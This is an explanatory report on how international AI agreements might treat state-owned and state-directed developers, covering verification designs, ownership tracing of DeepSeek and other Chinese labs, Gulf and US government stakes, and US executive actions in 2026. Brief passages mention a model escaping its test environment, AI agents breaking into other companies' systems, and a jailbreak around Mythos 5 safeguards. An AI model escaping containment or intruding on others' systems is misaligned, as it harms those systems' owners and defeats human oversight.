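# State-owned and state-directed AI developers in international AI agreements

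## Why would an AI agreement need to tell firms from states?

A frontier developer is a company, laboratory or public body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the well-known ones are privately owned, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, although DeepSeek has a state shareholder. A state-owned developer is one in which a government holds a majority of the shares or votes. A state-directed developer is one whose important decisions a government can shape or order without owning it.

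The difference between firms and states matters for international AI agreements because treaties bind states, while companies do most of the training. A state can check a company that is separate from it and tell other governments what it found. When the company is closely tied to the state, that report is closer to a government's account of its own conduct, and a rival has reason to be more suspicious of it.

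### What an agreement might require

No international agreement yet limits the training of frontier models. An American-Chinese dialogue on governing such models was up for discussion at the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Proposals range from a deal between two states to a multilateral treaty with its own inspectors. Most emphasize verification because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a state that restrains its own developers while a rival secretly does not may be at a strategic disadvantage, so it will want proof before it agrees.

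*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strictest drafts. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual sums a computer performs). For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run before it starts, estimate its size, and give supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. States must also register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

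*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a milder scheme, which would allow large training runs under licence. Developers would describe each planned model to a national regulator in advance, and the developer or an outside body would test it for dangers to the public. Firms that train models with more than a set amount of computing power would also need licences, as would large data centres.

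Agreements could also require incident reports. Nuclear agreements already require a state to report without delay any unusual event suggesting that it has lost nuclear material. An AI version might cover the theft of a model, or a model that broke out of its test environment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three uses for inspections: locating computing power, confirming that a known site is not conducting a large training run, and confirming that safety test results are authentic.

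### Duties on states, or duties on firms

An agreement can assign these duties in two basic ways. In the first, an international agency deals with states. Governments agree on a standard, and each writes it into its own law. A national authority (the office that gathers reports from operators in its country) enforces the standard and reports to the agency, which judges whether the state has complied. For example, after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 to bind American companies to it. Scher and colleagues cite that law as a precedent for AI.

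The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works largely in this way. It uses records, reports and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the state keeps the accounts of nuclear material and reports each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month. IAEA inspectors then take their own measurements. The state may object to a proposed inspector and may send officials along on visits. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. The state's duty extends to the private sector. According to the IAEA's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons & Nuclear Security* (2011), states that accept an additional protocol must describe certain nuclear research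 even if they neither fund nor control it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, is less involved with companies. It audits how well its 193 member states oversee aviation. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, these audits do not cover airlines, airports or other operators. Other governments impose the penalties. If American regulators find that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, they can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. Trager and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI, in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified states.

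In the second design, the agency deals with the firm itself. Forestry has a private version, where auditors certify individual timber companies against an international standard. For AI, the agency would receive reports from the developer, inspect its data centres and perhaps license its models. Trager and colleagues include this as an option for governments that lack the staff to do the work themselves, but they leave penalties to the home state.

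Inspecting firms directly and leaving inspection to their governments both have drawbacks. Inspectors who look closely enough to judge a model may learn how to build it, so Trager and colleagues leave the most advanced firms to their own governments. They also expect a national regulator to react faster to a violation. The argument for international inspection is credibility. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency to a lift inspection company and remarked that people would put less faith in a notice saying the owner of the house had done the inspection. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a range from self-reporting, through ICAO-style audits of states, to inspections of large data centres, and note that agreement may become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. A real treaty would probably combine the two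 designs. IAEA inspectors, for example, inspect privately run plants under an agreement with the state.

### Why both designs need a separation

Blix's comparison depends on knowing who owns the house. A national authority's report on a private developer has value because the authority has its own duties and little to gain from hiding the developer's faults. The second design also requires the firm to be separate from the state. An agency that writes to a firm expects the firm's own answer, and a firm that takes orders from a ministry may not be free to give one.

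The IAEA's model text lists the factors that decide how often and how closely inspectors visit a plant. One is the extent to which operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system. A state whose plants and accountants belong to the same organisation remains in the inspection system, but the IAEA may take the overlap into account when it plans inspections.

Separation between firms and states could matter more for AI than for uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. Inspectors who distrust a state's uranium accounts can weigh the uranium, but to check a safety test they need the code, logs and staff of the developer that ran it. The contrast is weaker for limits on computing power, since inspectors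 can count chips.

A well-drafted treaty could arguably make the distinction unnecessary. Scher and colleagues would have each state promise neither to conduct a forbidden training run nor to permit one by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so the state would be in breach whoever owned the developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar position from human rights law, which binds private AI firms only weakly but obliges governments to supervise dangerous activity whether the developer is public or private.

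This reply is right that the duty exists, and drafters would do well to copy the wording. But it does not settle how much a report is worth as evidence or how an inspector gets in, and it does not help where a treaty excludes some AI. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to "civilian" AI, defined as everything except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Under that definition, a government might remove a training run from the agreement by taking command of it, and somebody would have to decide whether the government was really in command.

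### Five ties between a developer and a state

The labels "state-owned" and "private" are too coarse for that decision. A developer can have at least five kinds of tie to a government, and any one of them can exist without the others.

Ownership is a share in a company and normally in its profits, while votes are the power to decide questions at a shareholders' meeting or on the board. Owners often have votes, but companies can issue some shares with many votes and others with none. A government fund might own a fifth of a developer and have no say in it. A golden share, by contrast, is a small government holding with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto.

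Legal command is the power to order a developer to do something, or to stop, regardless of who owns it. In 2023 the US government used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results, although it owned none of those companies.

A developer that needs government contracts, subsidies, chips or electricity has a motive to please whoever supplies them, even without being ordered to. The motive is weaker if the developer could find another supplier. The last tie is shared secrets. Once a developer's staff hold security clearances or its models run on classified networks, it knows things that it is not allowed to tell an inspector, even if it would like to.

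A government's ties to an AI developer do not always give it control over the developer's work. Anthropic had put its models into classified government systems, yet in early 2026 it was in open dispute with the Pentagon over their military use. A government can also own a public university laboratory's building and pay its salaries but leave the choice of research to the scientists.

The Cairo Review essay argues that ownership is a poor guide to state control in both leading countries. It describes the United States as already in a "soft nationalization", meaning growing government control over privately owned developers. In its view, Beijing has less need to seize companies because it can already steer them through procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power. This is one commentator's reading, and its forecasts may prove wrong, but most of the instruments it lists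 for both countries would not appear in a shareholder register.

### One training run, four developers

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a new model on 100,000 AI chips. If the chips are H100s running at half their rated speed, the run passes 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, so the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid it. The example therefore assumes a looser agreement, which allows the run if the developer reports it beforehand, an inspector visits while it is under way, and it uses no more computing than the report declared. The chips, code and model are the same in all four cases, and only the developer differs.

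| Developer | Ownership | Votes | Legal command | Dependence | Shared secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: private firm with no government work | None | None | Ordinary law | None | None |
| B: private firm with a classified contract | None | None | Ordinary law and contract terms | Contract income | Yes |
| C: private firm in which a state fund has the only outside vote | Minority stake | The founders and the fund; other investors have none | Ordinary law | Some, on the fund's capital | None |
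| D: state-owned laboratory | Full | Full | Direct orders | Budget and chips | Possible |

At Developer A, the chief executive signs a declaration to the national authority. An official there checks it and signs the state's report to the agency, so two organisations with different interests have signed off on the figures. Developer B's report has the same two signatures. But if its classified work runs in the same data centre, the defence ministry may insist on removing details before the national authority sees them. If the run is a military project, a treaty limited to civilian AI might not require a report.

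Developer C's papers look just like A's, but the government that employs the checking official also controls a fund with a vote in the firm. This matters more if the fund votes on the budget for chips, which affects training runs, than if it votes only on the sale of the company. At Developer D, the director is a public servant, and one minister may be responsible for both signatures. The second design, in which the agency deals with developers directly, would not change much here, because the laboratory is part of the state.

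An inspector needs permission to enter both the country and the building. For A, the government controls entry to the country and the firm controls entry to the building, so the government needs a domestic law that lets it compel the firm. At B, military security officers will want a say over which rooms and screens the inspector sees. C's managers decide for themselves, unless the fund's vote covers access. The government behind D can grant or refuse both permissions with a single order, and D has no private owner who could challenge that order in court.

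The distinction affects who is responsible for a breach. Suppose the developer uses twice the computing power it declared. A's government has to explain why it failed to prevent this, but it can point to its laws, fine the firm and say that the firm deceived it. D's government has no such defence, because the laboratory's act was the government's own. For B and C, responsibility depends on attribution, the legal step by which a company's act counts as an act of a state. Neither a contract nor a vote is enough to settle that alone. Other governments would want to know which case applied before they chose a response. They might ask A's government to supervise its firms more strictly, but if they complained about D, they would be accusing the government itself of breaking the agreement.

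## Which AI developers do governments own?

Governments own few of the developers that train the most capable models. As far as is publicly known, the American government held no shares in any leading developer in early December 2026, though Gulf state funds held shares in several. In China, the state has invested in most of the best-known start-ups, usually by taking a minority stake through investment funds. Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China also have developers that a government founded or controls as majority owner, but these have mostly trailed the private firms.

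### DeepSeek's outside investors

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose R1 model became famous in early 2025, had no outside investors for its first three years. It relied on profits from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In June 2026 it raised slightly more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang was the largest backer, investing about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Some had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. The other main investors were the internet company Tencent with 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL with 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital with 3 billion each, according to Jennifer Read in *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*.

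The Information, an American technology news site, first reported the unusual terms, and The Standard in Hong Kong carried a Reuters summary. Commercial investors could not buy shares in DeepSeek itself, so they bought units in a limited partnership that Liang manages, which invested in DeepSeek. They therefore share in any gains but have no votes, and they must keep their units for five years. Read adds that in return they get financial information and a preferential right to join later rounds.

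The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a Chinese state fund, got better terms than other investors in DeepSeek. It bought shares directly in the company, kept its voting rights, and can sell its shares at any time.

Reuters could not immediately confirm these terms, but the size of the fund's stake can be calculated. The fund paid about 1 billion yuan, and Read puts the company's value above 330 billion, so the stake is about 0.3%. Later reports give more exact figures. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives a value of more than 350 billion yuan, based on a stock-exchange disclosure by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the fund's payment at about 980 million yuan. Dividing 980 million by 350 billion gives 0.28%. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026),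 a study of Chinese AI companies' ownership records, reached the same figure by tracing the shareholders. The size of the stake is therefore fairly certain, but the claim that it carries voting rights comes from press reports.

With 0.28% of the vote, the state fund cannot outvote Liang, to whom WireScreen attributes 81.6% of the company. But it can attend shareholders' meetings, and Chinese company law lets any shareholder of a limited company read the minutes and financial reports. The fund may also have negotiated a veto or other special rights, but none has become public.

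State investors played a much larger part in DeepSeek's second round, in the autumn of 2026. The company raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. State-owned investors, including the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied 27% of the money, against 2% in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which cites The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The partnership for this round holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, so a 27% share of the partnership amounts to 4.7% of the company. With what remains of the national fund's June stake, state-linked investors now own roughly 5%.

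Their voting power has not grown to match. 郑 reports that the new investors again put their money into a partnership and received no votes. The national AI fund contributed another 1 billion yuan, and it is not publicly known whether the fund received votes in return.

Liang still controls the new partnership, although other people own almost all of it. His company's share fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors joined, but the company is still the managing partner, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). Liang can therefore direct the partnership's 17.3% stake in DeepSeek.

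### How to trace a stake through several funds

A company's share register lists only its direct shareholders. If one of them is a fund, the register may not show who invested in it. Look-through ownership is a final owner's share of the company, calculated by tracing every fund and partnership in between.

In an invented example, a city's finance bureau owns 60% of a fund. The fund owns 25% of a partnership, and the partnership owns 20% of an AI developer. Only the partnership appears on the developer's register. To find the city's share, the analyst multiplies the three holdings:

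0.60 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.03, or 3%

The bureau might also own 10% of a second fund, which holds 15% of the developer directly. That route adds 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%, and brings the city's total to 4.5%.

The total measures the city's claim on the developer's value. It is a poor measure of voting power, because a private manager may run the partnership, as Liang does at DeepSeek. Multiplying can also understate a government's control. Suppose a ministry owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a developer. The ministry's look-through share is only 13.3%, but the ministry can outvote everyone else at each level, so it can normally choose the developer's board. To assess control, an analyst has to check who holds the majority and who manages the entity at each level, as well as multiplying the percentages.

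The same calculation gives China Mobile a stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek. It supplied about 7.7% of the second round, according to Yicai Global, and 7.7% of 17.3% is about 1.3%. China Mobile has no vote, although its stake is more than four times the one that the national AI fund bought in June.

### State money in five Chinese start-ups

WireScreen applied this method in August 2026 to five Chinese start-ups that build frontier models. Its figures for DeepSeek predate the second round.

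| Developer | State share | Main holders of control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Liang Wenfeng, with an 81.6% economic interest and the votes of the partnership |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Yang Zhilin, the founder, with 51.8% |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |
| StepFun | State investors, percentage not yet known | Unclear until a new register is available |
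| MiniMax | No figure given | Yan Junjie, a founder, with 72.1% of votes when the company listed |

Government bodies hold indirect stakes in Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot. None of the thirteen direct shareholders in its Chinese company is a government body, but WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships among them back to their investors and found eighteen government bodies. The largest holding, 7.4%, belongs to the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages a national pension reserve. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, and the central government's agency for state companies has 1.3%. The other fifteen are local or provincial offices with 1% or less each.

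Zhipu's ownership is easier to trace because it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its prospectus gives the holdings of the government and Tsinghua University. Tsinghua is a public university, so a broad count of the state's share would include its holding and come to 8.4%. Shanghai state investment companies and China Life joined a StepFun funding round in January 2026. StepFun changed its legal form in April, and WireScreen is waiting for the new register before it calculates percentages. MiniMax's founder keeps control through shares with extra votes, although his companies held only 22.7% of all shares after MiniMax sold new stock in July.

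These figures depend on what counts as the state. Moonshot's 18.1% leaves out a further 4.5% that WireScreen attributes to state enterprises, 3.6% to government-guided funds and 1.8% to state-linked insurers. WireScreen does not add these categories together. A state investor such as a pension reserve may also be interested in little except returns. American public pension funds invest heavily in venture capital, so the same tracing would probably show that American state and city governments hold indirect stakes in some American developers, though few people would call those developers state-backed for that reason.

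Chinese filings also cover only the company inside mainland China. Many start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where foreign investors and often the founders hold their shares, and the parent's shareholder register is generally private. Contracts can pass the Chinese company's profits up to the parent, so a share of the Chinese company may be worth less than its percentage suggests. The 18.1% figure for Moonshot is the state's share of the Beijing company, and the state's share of the whole group could be quite different. MiniMax is the exception. Its parent is listed, so its published figures cover the whole group.

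The third limit is the age of the figures. WireScreen took them on 6 August 2026, and by November DeepSeek's state-linked share had risen from 0.28% to about 5%. If a treaty relied on yearly declarations of ownership, those declarations could be badly out of date within months.

### Golden shares and the national AI fund

The best-known Chinese golden share is in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and developer of the Doubao chatbot. In 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. One of the three was a fund that China's internet regulator had helped to set up. The purchase gave the company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it appointed an official from the regulator.

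An ordinary shareholder with 1% would not normally get a board seat. A director sees plans before they become public and can object to them, and other directors may hesitate to defy someone from the office that regulates their business. However, the stake is in the subsidiary that held important licences for ByteDance's Chinese media apps, not in the Cayman Islands parent. ByteDance has maintained that the stake has no effect on its business outside China. It is unclear how much say the seat gives over the group's AI models, since other subsidiaries may be responsible for them.

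The United States has also used a golden share, although not yet in an AI developer. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government took one in U.S. Steel. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A table of ownership percentages would show this holding as approximately zero.

China's national AI fund works more like an ordinary investor, but with a policy aim. It started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third of the government's large semiconductor funds, according to the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang in The Wire China. Its two investments in DeepSeek total about 3% of that money. Zhang argues that the fund is building a supply chain that does not need foreign technology. If DeepSeek adapts its popular models to Chinese chips, more customers will want those chips.

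Zhang's account fits the fund's origins, but the effect of the stake is hard to see. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, DeepSeek's V4 model already ran on Huawei chips in April 2026, two months before the fund invested. American export controls had also given DeepSeek a strong commercial reason to use Chinese chips. The investment may reward or reinforce a choice the company had already made.

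### Developers that belong to a state

Some developers meet the definition of state-owned without anyone having to trace their ownership. Abu Dhabi's government founded the Technology Innovation Institute in 2020 as the applied research arm of its Advanced Technology Research Council. The institute is a public body with no private shareholders. Its Falcon 180B model, released in September 2023, had 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training computation, gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly four times the limit above which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training. The leading models have since grown far larger.

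Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company, which builds data centres and develops Arabic-language models. In October 2025 the oil company Aramco agreed in outline to take a large minority stake in HUMAIN. Because the Saudi state and its wealth fund own nearly all of Aramco, the deal would hardly change the state's combined direct and indirect stake in HUMAIN.

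Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, makes the GigaChat models. The Russian government owns 50% of the bank plus one share, and private investors own the rest. The finance ministry bought the government's stake from the central bank in 2020. The extra share makes the bank state-owned by any majority test and prevents the other shareholders from outvoting the government.

China has both state laboratories and state companies that train models. WireScreen describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a state-controlled non-profit, the Shanghai AI Laboratory as state-backed and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen as government-funded. Look-through ownership is of little use for such bodies because they have no shares to trace. An inspector would need to know who founded and funds each laboratory and who appoints its director.

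China Mobile and China Telecom are easier to classify because the central government controls both through state holding companies. China Mobile trains the Jiutian language models, and China Telecom trains the TeleChat models. Since the autumn, both companies have also held a stake in DeepSeek. A state-owned developer can therefore be a passive investor in a private rival, and an agreement that counted only the state's own laboratories would miss such investments.

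The American government also owns AI research capacity. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers and train models for scientific work, but they have not led in general-purpose AI. Ownership and daily management are separate here too, since the government owns the buildings and machines but outside contractors run nearly all of the laboratories and employ most of the staff.

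### Gulf money in American developers

Foreign governments own shares in American developers. The most active is Abu Dhabi, which created an AI investment company called MGX in 2024. MGX's founding partners were the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the technology group G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and in Elon Musk's xAI that December. It was also one of the lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the same xAI round, and it joined an earlier Anthropic round in September 2025. HUMAIN announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026, shortly after SpaceX agreed to take over xAI.

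Outsiders can estimate only an upper limit for the Gulf funds' stakes in these companies. They cannot calculate the stakes as WireScreen did for Moonshot, because American states do not publish private companies' shareholder lists. Anthropic's February 2026 round valued the company at $380 billion, so the investors in that round together bought about 8% of it, and MGX must have bought less than that.

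Few of the voting terms are public either. In 2024, a company linked to Mubadala bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The purchase gave Abu Dhabi a financial stake but no formal say, much like DeepSeek's commercial investors.

Outsiders can currently examine government ownership of Chinese developers more closely than that of American ones. That would change when OpenAI and Anthropic list on a stock exchange, because American rules require investors to disclose holdings of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. Smaller holdings could still remain undisclosed.

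### The proposed American stake in OpenAI

The American government began to discuss becoming a shareholder in AI developers in 2026. On 5 June President Trump said that it might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of such companies, and that no legal mechanism existed for either plan.

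By early July, OpenAI was in preliminary talks about a smaller offer, which would give the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a plan in which other leading developers would also put 5% into a single government fund. OpenAI executives compared it to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need an act of Congress.

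Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the proposed stake at 1% to 5% and reports that OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported no talks with Anthropic about a government stake.

The main precedent is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had already approved to support American chip factories. Intel described the stake as passive when it announced the deal. The government received no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions.

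The government's investment in Intel is part of a wider policy. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counted 30 announced government investments in companies, worth $26.7 billion, which several departments had made separately. Intel needed the money more obviously than OpenAI does, and the podcast's hosts wondered whether OpenAI was really seeking public goodwill or government contracts. Zhang raises another concern, that a government may hesitate to regulate a company in which it holds shares.

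The last detailed accounts of the OpenAI talks date from July 2026, and no completed deal had become public by early December. A 5% stake would still leave OpenAI far from state-owned. Its effect on control would depend on whether the shares carried votes and who cast them, and neither is publicly settled.

### Why percentages are a poor guide to control

A government with more than half the votes can normally choose a company's board, while one with 0.28% of ordinary votes cannot. Between those extremes, the rights attached to a government's shares matter more than how many it holds.

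| Government holding | Share of the company | Formal say |
|---|---|---|
| United States in U.S. Steel | Approximately zero | Vetoes over listed decisions |
| China's national AI fund in DeepSeek, June 2026 | 0.28% | Ordinary votes |
| Chinese state bodies in ByteDance's subsidiary | 1% | One of three board seats |
| China Mobile in DeepSeek | About 1.3% | None |
| United States in Intel | About 10% | Votes pledged to the board on most questions |
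| Russia in Sberbank | 50% plus one share | Majority |

Except at Sberbank, the size of these holdings is almost no guide to how much control the government has. The American government's share of Intel is about ten times the Chinese state's share of the ByteDance subsidiary, but the American government has no seat on Intel's board. A rival government that looked only at the percentages might misjudge which company is under more state control.

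Ownership matters even when it brings no voting rights. A government with a large passive stake gains when the developer grows, so it has a financial reason to protect the company. Investors without votes can also refuse to invest in the next funding round, which matters to a company that needs to buy more chips every year. This risk is smaller for DeepSeek than for most developers, because its second round raised twice as much as it had first planned.

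The White House has also pressed OpenAI without owning any shares in it. In mid-2026 it asked the company to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source quoted by NBC Palm Springs. At the time, a 5% government stake in OpenAI was still only a proposal.

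## How do governments direct developers they do not own?

The American and Chinese governments can influence private developers without owning shares in them. Washington has relied mainly on military contracts and early access to new models, though in June 2026 it also used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Beijing checks AI services before the public can use them, requires companies to accommodate party organisations, and has a say in who gets chips, who travels abroad and who may buy a company. Some of these tools are legally binding, while others work because developers expect to be worse off if they refuse.

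### Military contracts and secret networks

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The developers agreed to build prototype tools for combat and office work. The Pentagon initially committed slightly less than $2 million to OpenAI. Even the full $200 million would have equalled about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion.

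A contract binds only a developer that chooses to sign it, and these contracts were too small for any of the four developers to depend on. The contracts matter more as a route into classified government work. Anthropic's models reached a classified network in late 2024 through the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Models on such a network run on computers cut off from the public internet, and the staff who support them need security clearances. The developer normally sees less of how customers use the model than it does on its commercial service.

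Anthropic tried to set limits in advance, offering to support lawful national security work except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto, and the dispute went to court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. A government that can turn to a rival supplier has less need to compel any one developer.

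The closest reported tie is with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks. The Cairo Review describes reports from early June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It adds that Anthropic had placed software engineers inside the agency. The NSA rarely confirms such work, so outsiders cannot tell how extensive it is. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are right, Anthropic was helping one part of the Pentagon while in a dispute with another.

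### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Officials in Washington then began to discuss whether the government should see such models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump planned to sign an order on the subject in front of technology executives on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

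The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design the following process.

1. The government tests a model's hacking skills against a classified benchmark.
2. If the model passes a threshold, the director of the NSA may label it a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
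4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or any other mandatory approval for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

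The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside it. The label also depends on what a model can do, whereas several of the proposed treaties limit the computing power used in training. American officials could follow the order fully and still know little about some training runs that a treaty would cover.

Lawyers expected the voluntary process to become harder to avoid. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, pointed out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the secret threshold, and that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard once most large companies join. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, noted that the order does not penalize developers for staying out, but warned that those who do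 could find it harder to win government contracts. They also advised developers to have staff with security clearances ready for the tests, which would add to the secrets that developers share with the government.

### What the government has done since

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House refused to disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

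Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer could affect an international agreement, since foreign inspectors might need the kind of access that the American government now gets. It could also affect existing arrangements, such as those under which Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release with the developers' consent.

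On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

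The accord had no deadlines until early December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies negotiated the timetable with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence.

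The Commerce Department has a centre that evaluates frontier models with their developers' agreement. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent, and the request could make it harder for other governments to treat its findings as purely technical.

### The Fable 5 restriction

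Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration restricted two AI models without using it. Anthropic was offering Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department cited national security and told the company to stop every foreign national from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed the letter.

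Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a company that sells AI over the internet cannot easily check every user's citizenship, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

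The reason for the ban is still disputed. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. RANE says the White House feared that China could use the technique. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Amazon's role is unusual because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become something like regulators of the developers they serve.

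The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They had lasted 18 days.

On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6, as the White House had requested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

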